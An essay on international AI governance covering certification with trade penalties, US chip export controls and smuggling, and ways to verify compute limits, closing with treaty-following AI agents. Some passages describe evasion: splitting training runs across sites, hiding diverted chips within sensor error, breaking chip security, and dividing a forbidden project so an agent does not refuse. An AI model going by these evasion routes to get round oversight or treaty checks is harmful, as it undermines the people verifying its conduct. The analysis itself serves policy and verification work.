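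AI models differ in important ways from the materials these treaties control. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and ships could carry away Syria's chemicals. A model's weights are a computer file, so a developer can delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few drives. Thieves may also have taken a copy already. No treaty body could certify a model's destruction the way the OPCW certified the destruction of Syria's declared stocks. This strengthens the case for acting before training, while the developer still needs a large and expensive supply of chips.

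International regimes already reach private companies, which matters for AI because companies lead its development, whereas governments ran the nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants, the Montreal Protocol made governments close private factories, and the regimes for aviation and money laundering also cover companies. But the illegal CFC-11 producers were small firms that China's government could shut down without losing much. A government would find it much harder to act against a frontier developer on which its economy and armed forces depend.

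AI probably differs most from the subjects of the four treaties in how much a state could gain from a breach. Nuclear weapons earn a country no income, and chemical weapons have limited military value for a state with modern conventional forces. Finke observes that AI combines a risk of human extinction, as with nuclear and biological weapons, with the economic sacrifice that environmental treaties require. A state that secretly trained a more capable model could gain both military power and a lead in many industries, so G would be larger than in any of the four treaties. It might need only months to train the model and put it to use, whereas the Security Council took 13 years to penalise North Korea.

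DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits on CFCs when it expected to sell the replacements. Developers of frontier AI models have no equally profitable substitute for them, so a treaty would be more likely to win these developers' support if it left a large market for models below the limit.

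## Trade penalties: certifying countries and withholding chips

The Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to join by restricting members' trade with non-members. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes something similar for advanced AI. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would audit how well each country oversees its AI developers and certify the countries that meet a common standard. Members would refuse imports that incorporate AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries AI chips and other inputs. Nobody has tried the import ban, but US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, in place since 2022, give some evidence of what withholding chips can achieve.

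### How certification would work

The IAIO would certify countries, and each country's regulator would inspect its companies. Auditors would check whether a country had put the international standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. Trager and colleagues left company inspections to national regulators partly to protect trade secrets, since foreign inspectors inside a leading laboratory might learn how it trains its models. A country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect companies on its behalf, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

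In one version of the standards, a certified country would require three licences:

- Developers would need a licence to train or release any model above a compute threshold. The example given is 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
- A company that trains such models would also need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need a licence too. They could not rent chips to unlicensed developers, and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

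Each member bans the trade under its own law, so no treaty has to give the IAIO power over anyone. A country that never agreed to the standards could still lose its markets in member countries.

A trade ban also hurts the country that imposes it, so each member is tempted to leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans themselves a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certification, and governments would have to organise to avoid imposing a penalty. They concede that this stronger version would be harder to launch. It could also collapse if a large market left and others followed to keep trading with it.

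The proposal covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. A government could therefore exempt a developer by putting it under military control, although the developer might then struggle to sell its models abroad.

### An imaginary country fails its audit

Varona, an imaginary country, earns $300 million a year from business software that contains locally trained AI, and $200 million from renting AI chips to foreign developers. Its parliament has copied the international standards into law. The IAIO's auditors find that the regulator has four employees and has never inspected a data centre. One operator is renting 5,000 chips to an unlicensed developer, which pays $40 million a year and avoids answering questions.

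The auditors send the government their findings and give it a year to act. Because the operator is a large taxpayer, the government does little, and the IAIO's board withdraws Varona's certificate.

Members then stop admitting Varonan software and other products that rely on Varonan AI, so a local maker of medical scanners has to show where its image-reading model came from. Chip suppliers cancel their deliveries. Developers from member countries move their training elsewhere, because they could not sell a Varona-trained model in their home countries.

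If four fifths of Varona's AI customers are in member countries, losing its certificate costs it $400 million a year. Even a one-in-four chance of that would have meant an expected loss of $100 million, well above the $40 million it earned from the unlicensed developer. The penalty would have deterred a government that made this calculation in advance.

Most of the loss falls on software companies that broke no rule, which is unfair but gives them a strong reason to lobby for reform. The government hires 30 inspectors and revokes the operator's licence. The auditors return, confirm that the new inspectors are doing their job, and recommend a new certificate. Members lift their bans about two years after imposing them, though by then some of Varona's customers have found other suppliers.

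Software would be the hardest part to police. Customs officers can stop a scanner at the border, but a Varonan company could sell access to its model through a website, or publish the weights for a company in a member country to build into its own product. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would have to develop export controls further to deal with software.

### The aviation model

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how governments oversee their airlines and airports. It can flag a "significant safety concern" but has no power to ground an aircraft. National regulators act on the standards instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs its own assessments and can bar airlines from a country that fails to meet ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related rules.

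The American agency downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add any, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the agency restored the country's rating in September 2023. Outside experts can also help a country meet the standards again. After ICAO found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and Kyrgyzstan resolved it.

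As evidence that the system works, Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown several thousandfold. Flying clearly became much safer, but better engines, radar and pilot training would have cut accidents even without audits, so the figures cannot show how much the threat of losing routes contributed.

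### What the grey list costs

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its evaluators check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and use 11 intended outcomes to judge how well those laws work in practice. Countries that have serious weaknesses but agree to fix them go on a "grey list", and the worst cases go on a "black list".

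The FATF's black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The FATF asked governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar.

Much of the penalty for being on the FATF's grey list comes from banks and investors, because dealing with a listed country means more paperwork and risk. The FATF doesn't ask governments to penalise these countries. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

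A later study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect. It combined data on bank transactions, capital flows and foreign exchange, and estimated that inflows from banking and investment fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compared inflows just before and after each announcement, which helps separate the effect of the listing from a country's existing troubles, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed less, and that result was less robust.

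Even the lower estimates are large for a penalty that consists of putting a country on a list. For an economy with a GDP of $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, they amount to $325 million to $650 million a quarter.

Monaco is an example of how a country gets off the FATF's grey list. It had been listed since June 2024, and by October 2026 the FATF had found Monaco's action plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). The FATF removed it on 30 October, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also put Vietnam on notice over slow reforms, as Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

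The listing worked on Monaco because Monaco's economy depends partly on finance and its government knew what it had to change. North Korea has faced countermeasures since 2011 without reforming, but it had few links to the world's banks to lose.

Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But the FATF found that countries were much better at passing laws than at making them work, and nobody has a good measure of how much money criminals launder. An AI certifier could face the same problem, since a government can pass a licensing law much faster than it can train people to inspect a frontier model.

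### Whether world trade law allows it

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate between each other's goods, and banning imports from one country appears to break that promise. Trager and colleagues argue that exceptions in the trade agreements would cover an AI-related import ban. Members may restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industries.

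WTO panels judge whether a measure is necessary by weighing the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how far it restricts trade. They also ask whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. The authors expect an AI ban to pass this test if it follows international standards and reduces risk.

WTO judges have already ruled on an import ban that depended on certifying countries. The United States refused shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme it used at home, negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and refused certificates without a hearing or written reasons.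 It had also barred shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country.

The United States then agreed to accept any comparably effective programme and made a serious effort to negotiate. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

The IAIO would therefore need to hold hearings, explain its decisions and accept different national laws that achieve the same result. Its weakest point would be its treatment of careful companies in countries with lax oversight. Varona's scanner maker could argue that members had the milder alternative of testing its model directly. Members could answer that tests cannot yet prove a model safe, so they have to rely on oversight of how developers build it.

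They could also invoke the trade agreements' security exceptions, which let a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review such claims, but the United States rejects this.

A government that loses a WTO case can often block the result by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has refused to approve new ones. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop a determined group of large economies from imposing an AI ban, and it would give Varona little protection if they misused one.

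### Who would write the rules

Poorer countries have good reason to distrust such a system. The G7 created the FATF, and most countries on its grey list are poor or middle-income. The United States has never been on the list, although FATF evaluators rated it non-compliant in 2016 with its standard for disclosing who really owns companies. However, the FATF has listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa in recent years.

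The EU also has its own list, which covers only "third countries" outside the bloc, according to the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*. Bulgaria, an EU member, could therefore appear on the FATF's list but not on the EU's. A country outside the EU may have to satisfy both bodies before its penalty ends.

Trager and colleagues would give seats on the IAIO's board to countries with frontier developers, countries without them, technical experts and civil society. They would also have the IAIO help governments build up their regulators and share the benefits of safe AI. These measures would make the rules fairer, but the leading countries would still know most about the technology and would probably draft the standards. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager,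 Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major players. That would save time, but it would present everyone else with finished rules.

Unequal power would also limit what certification could achieve. If the IAIO withdrew the United States' certificate, the other members would have to give up many of the best models. They could hardly threaten to withhold chips, because American companies design most chips, although Taiwan makes them and the Netherlands supplies essential machines. The rules might therefore barely constrain the country with the most frontier developers, even though they could ruin Varona's AI industry. China depends on foreign chips more than the United States does, so it is the more realistic target for an export ban.

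### The US chip controls and their reversals

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with slower chips that fell just within the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

The policy has since changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups with different access to chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. It also halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

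In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing speed, and that the US government would take 25% of the sales revenue. Nvidia still could not sell China its newest chips, called Blackwell.

China then held up the sales. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, no H200s had reportedly reached China by the time Trump met Xi in May 2026, because the Communist Party had restricted purchases. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the United States had licensed a wider group of buyers, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

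The Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

The 100,000 H200s in such an allowance could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's law, in about 29 days. This assumes the chips run at 40% of their top speed, which gives a combined total of about 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

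US policy on chip exports was inconsistent in November. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. But on 16 November the Commerce Department published a rule that tightened control over chips in foreign data centres. The rule requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that chip sales to China needed no further restrictions (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

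### Smuggling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China this way. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on court cases, online advertisements and interviews with traders. Senators pressed Huang to say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of being one channel, but he did not give them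 a number.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts Megaspeed's history, drawing partly on the *New York Times*. In October 2023 the United States barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, a newly registered Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and needed no licence because it was Singaporean on paper.

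Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. The export rules did not stop companies from selling chips to a Chinese-owned firm inside the United States.

Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In his prepared *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also described new software for detecting smuggled chips and said that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire, who favours strict controls, sees the case as at least a huge compliance failure and a warning against leaving enforcement to the seller.

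Chinese companies have also been able to rent restricted chips in other countries without breaking the rules. The November rule bans them from renting large quantities and requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

### The effect on Chinese developers

The controls have probably limited Chinese developers' computing power more than the quality of their models. China has about a fifth as much AI supercomputing power as the United States, according to the UN panel, but CSIS estimates that the American lead in frontier models is months rather than years.

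DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of the slower chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls. That year its founder said the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

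Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage with more efficient methods and smuggled or rented chips. American companies say these developers have also used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Export controls on chips do not stop distillation.

This is hard to turn into a single estimate, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with all the chips they wanted. A gap of a few months could mean that the controls failed, or that they kept Chinese developers from catching up.

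### Why this is not a penalty for a breach

Varona could recover its trade by hiring inspectors and closing a loophole. China could not regain access to chips through similar reforms, because the United States did not impose the chip controls for breaking a rule on AI safety. Shortly before the controls began, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Better safety practices in China would not serve that aim, and might work against it if they made Chinese models more useful.

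This matters for the deterrence condition, p × F > G. F is the extra loss that a breach causes, so

F = loss after a breach − loss when complying.

If a chip shortage costs China $20 billion a year whether or not it reports AI accidents, the penalty for hiding them (F) is zero, and the shortage gives China no reason to report them. If suppliers would sell chips to China if it reported its accidents and refuse if it hid them, F would be $20 billion a year.

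The reversals had little to do with safety either. The US government eased the controls in return for a share of revenue and during wider trade negotiations. China could reasonably conclude that it gets chips by bargaining, and that the US might break a promise to keep supplying them in the next dispute.

To use chips as a penalty, the United States would have to specify what China must do, let someone else verify it, and then sell China the chips. Many American officials would refuse to sell them, because the chips would also strengthen China's armed forces. The November rule could more easily become a conditional penalty for the five newly covered countries. If the Commerce Department exempted any government that tracked its chips and prosecuted smugglers, Malaysia or Singapore would have a clear way to regain easy access, much as Monaco had.

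### How long chips can serve as leverage

China's need for foreign chips is shrinking. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated that market, according to James. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the absence of chips from the May summit partly to Beijing's "reduced urgency" to win relief. Threatening to withhold the H200 also puts little pressure on a government that restricts purchases of it.

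Buying Chinese chips does not mean having enough of them. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines. How long the shortage lasts depends on whether supply grows faster than demand. If domestic factories meet a share s of the country's demand, and each year supply grows by a factor of a and demand by a factor of b, the country becomes self-sufficient after

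t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(a/b) years.

Record output at Huawei would not by itself end China's dependence, because demand may grow too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese factories meet a fifth of demand and double their output every year. They would catch up with demand in 2.3 years if it stayed constant, in 5.6 years if it grew by 50% a year, and never if it also doubled every year.

Controls on chipmaking equipment slow the growth of supply, so they can preserve the leverage for longer. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban exports to China of a class of advanced chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. McGuire expects Congress to pass it by the end of the year, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the restrictions on Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months. The second bill would stop a president from selling those chips for a share of the revenue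 or offering them in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety.

The leverage over China from withholding chips will probably last a few more years, weakening throughout. Negotiating and ratifying an AI treaty could also take years, so a treaty that relied on this leverage might come too late.

Countries without a chip industry will depend on imports for much longer, but not necessarily on imports from members of a certification scheme. If Chinese factories one day make more AI chips than China needs, they could also supply Varona. Members could then no longer cut off an uncertified country's chips unless China had joined the scheme.

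## Detecting violations of an AI agreement

A certifier can withdraw a country's trade privileges only if it can show the country broke a rule. Varona's auditors had an easy case, because the operator was renting out its 5,000 chips openly. A government that meant to cheat would hide the chips or lie about how it used them. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but from the outside a forbidden training run can look much like a chatbot serving customers.

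*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys tools for detecting violations and estimates how long they would take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, groups such tools into six "layers", each of which could in principle be used alone to check compliance. Both papers assume that the violator is a capable state willing to spend heavily on deceiving inspectors.

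### Why inspectors look for large clusters

Suppose a treaty limits how many operations anyone may use to train a model. The time a training run takes is

t = C ÷ (N × r),

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips and r the number of operations each chip sustains per second. A run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With ten times as many chips, it takes a tenth of the time.

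| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days |

A violator with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years for the larger run, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished. Finishing within a year would require about 8,000 chips, which would cost about $240 million at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues therefore concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This focus spares universities and small companies from inspection, but it can miss someone who runs a dangerous model on a small scale after others have trained it.

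A violator could also split the chips among several sites and train one model across them. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may then have to monitor fairly small data centres. One remedy they favour is to limit how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. This would hinder joint training, which requires the groups to keep exchanging large updates, but still let the chips answer users' questions, which takes little data. Engineers could probably build the limit with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

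### Finding the chips

Following chips from the factory is easier than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry of owners and locations in less than a year. Physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips at each site, install cameras and return to check a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips had gone missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300).

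The millions of chips that companies sold before the registry existed are a bigger problem. The central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If one operator gathered that many, and each ran at the speed assumed above, the operator could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three weeks. A registry that relied on owners to declare their chips would miss smuggled ones.

### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

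Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, developers declare their large computing jobs, and inspectors check that the declarations are true and complete. A sensible violator will target the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters, the violator will hide a cluster, so p in the deterrence condition cannot exceed 20%.

**Security features inside AI chips** could let them record their own work. One feature, secure boot, allows a chip to run only approved system software, which could then sign a certificate showing what code and data produced a model. The certificate would be the most precise evidence available. A related feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors test a model and learn only whether it passed, so the developer could keep the model's weights secret. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions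 of it, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some in a trial with Anthropic.

These features are probably not secure enough to stop a state. Lone researchers with little money have broken similar protections from leading companies, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling a chip. Replacing four million chips would cost about $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to take at least two years to develop, and new chips would then take more than a year to make up most of the world's supply. If the protection failed, inspectors might be able to copy the weights they were testing.

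Chips could also block any job that lacked a licence. That would enforce the rule as well as check compliance, but whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

**Network taps** are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts compare the sample with the job the developer declared, which could expose a false declaration or a large undeclared job. Engineers can add simple taps to existing data centres, but a tap that captures all the traffic would require redesigned networking hardware. Taps also handle some of a company's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to examine the design, and the owner would limit how much information could leave the building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a related device, a secure processor that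 shares a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, would take one to two years to develop and about one more year to manufacture and install.

Sensors that measure electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic signals can show roughly how much computing a company's chips did without revealing much about its work. Inspectors then check whether the declared jobs account for that amount. To test the declarations themselves, inspectors would repeat random parts of a training run and compare the results. This requires the developer's code and data, so it would have to happen in a jointly guarded cluster, where inspectors controlled the computers and the developer's side controlled what left the room. Governments would have to build these clusters first.

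Sensors are also imprecise. If they measure the work of 100,000 chips to within 5%, the owner could divert the equivalent of 5,000 chips without anyone noticing. That would be enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 19 months, or one of 10^25 in about two months.

Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Funders have spent little on that research. The study found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and projected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

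**Whistleblower programmes** need no new technology. Employees could read some of their employer's declarations in confidence, meet inspectors regularly and receive a reward for reporting a lie. An employee who reports only that a declaration is false reveals few trade secrets. Large projects have many potential informants. Meta, for example, credited 529 contributors on its Llama 3 models. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, inspectors have an 87% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.99^200). If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. A state would try to keep the group small and loyal, which will get easier as AI does more of the research.

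**Interviews** can reveal violations that employees don't intend to report. Inspectors question employees separately and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Interviews could start soon, and limiting them to an agreed list of topics would protect unrelated secrets, but well-prepared employees may lie convincingly. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

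**National intelligence agencies** already exist and can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the other side's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But spies also collect secrets that a treaty does not allow inspectors to see. The accusing state may refuse to publish its evidence, since that could expose its sources. Smaller countries could count on the United States and China to watch each other, but they would often have to take the accuser's word.

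### From suspicion to proof

Much of this evidence would be ambiguous. A data centre might use more electricity than expected because of a secret training run or because its cooling system is faulty. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then carry out a closer inspection, and only then demand a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty. A treaty can also make it a breach to refuse an inspection, so that a state gains less by shutting inspectors out.

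When a company violates the agreement, inspectors need to know whether its government was involved. A treaty could help by requiring governments to report violations in their territory. A government should normally learn of a large violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one would count as evidence that it was involved.

Secrecy makes it hard for inspectors to convince outsiders of their findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal which of them depended on the missing material. That may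 be enough for a public report, but governments would be reluctant to impose sanctions based on evidence they had not seen.

### How better algorithms weaken compute limits

Most of these checks are useful only if dangerous models take a lot of computing power to train. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The models below that level included some that had set performance records.

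The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face hack outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

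A lower threshold will also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after y years it needs

C(y) = C(0) ÷ g^y.

If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today and g is 3, it will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. A violator could then train a model with that capability in 290 days with 370 chips instead of 10,000, far below the scale the six layers are meant to monitor. Faster chips would reduce the number further. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more businesses and universities that pose little danger.

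*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring chips, since clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not all, and Nesov guessed that matching Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. Nesov's figures are speculative, but Nesov is right that a compute limit may still cover the most capable models after it has stopped covering most of the others.

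Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think inspectors should monitor the most advanced projects so that governments can prepare defences before the same capabilities become cheap to develop. States could gain more time by also limiting chip production or large experiments to find better algorithms, but this would slow progress on useful AI.

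### What to limit instead of a single training run

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a compute limit, a limit based on loss would account for better pretraining algorithms.

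Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone could also lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit as one part of a larger scheme but think developers could game it. For example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability.

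Capability tests measure the danger more directly. Anthropic would combine them with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI contributes to its own development, and outside evaluators with access to the company's internal work. But a test can find a dangerous capability only after a model has it, whereas inspectors can stop a large training run before it finishes. Inspectors also have to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer uses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

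A treaty could instead limit the total computing a developer spends on making AI more capable. If it limited only individual runs, to 10^26 operations each, a company with 100,000 chips could complete twelve runs just under the limit in a year and use what it learned to improve its methods.

The difficulty is deciding what counts towards the total. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some safety research and customer use, but this would give companies a reason to relabel other work as exempt. To limit this, Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignore activities that use little computing.

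Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor those figures. Inspectors could check that a company's categories added up to their own estimate of its total computing, but they would need to examine individual projects to tell whether the company had categorized them correctly.

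### Which duties are easier to check

Verifying a duty to publish a safety framework by a certain date, like the one in the Seoul commitments, requires none of this technology. A duty to test a model before release is harder to verify, but the developer has a reason to help because it can show that it complied by proving it ran the test on the right model. The EU can already demand access to a model to evaluate it.

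Failures to report incidents are moderately hard to detect, because an incident often leaves evidence outside the company, such as a hacked business or stolen weights for sale. Inspectors with that evidence only need to establish when the company knew and whether it reported in time. The duty to report covers dangerous models of any size, so it does not become obsolete when better algorithms make smaller models dangerous.

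A ban on training above a limit is the hardest of these duties to verify, because inspectors have to account for nearly all the large clusters a country might have. Governments that want an agreement soon could begin with publication, incident reports and a chip registry, and add limits as the technology for checking them improves. However, the easier duties do not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

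### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their users' instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If an official told such an agent to rent chips abroad for a secret training run, it would check the task against the treaty's text and refuse. These agents could prevent some violations if every government used them, and states might then accept less intrusive monitoring.

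The agents would have to interpret the treaty, and lawyers often disagree about what treaties mean. Governments could have them apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or write special rules and appoint a tribunal to settle disputes. The law would also have to settle who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. The article argues that an agent's actions should be treated as those of the state that deployed it, under an updated reading of the Articles on State Responsibility. It opposes giving agents legal personality. It does not cover agents that private companies deploy, although companies build most frontier models.

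Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make current AI systems follow such rules after a few years of research. Doing the same for much more capable systems may be extremely difficult, because it would require solving much of the general problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. An agent can also refuse a task only if it recognises it as a breach, so an official could avoid refusal by dividing a forbidden project into tasks that each look harmless.

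Other governments would also need proof that a state was using treaty-following agents and had not kept an unrestricted copy. Inspectors would have to check which models the state's computers were running, so they would still need the chip records, taps, sensors and informants that the proposal was meant to make less necessary.

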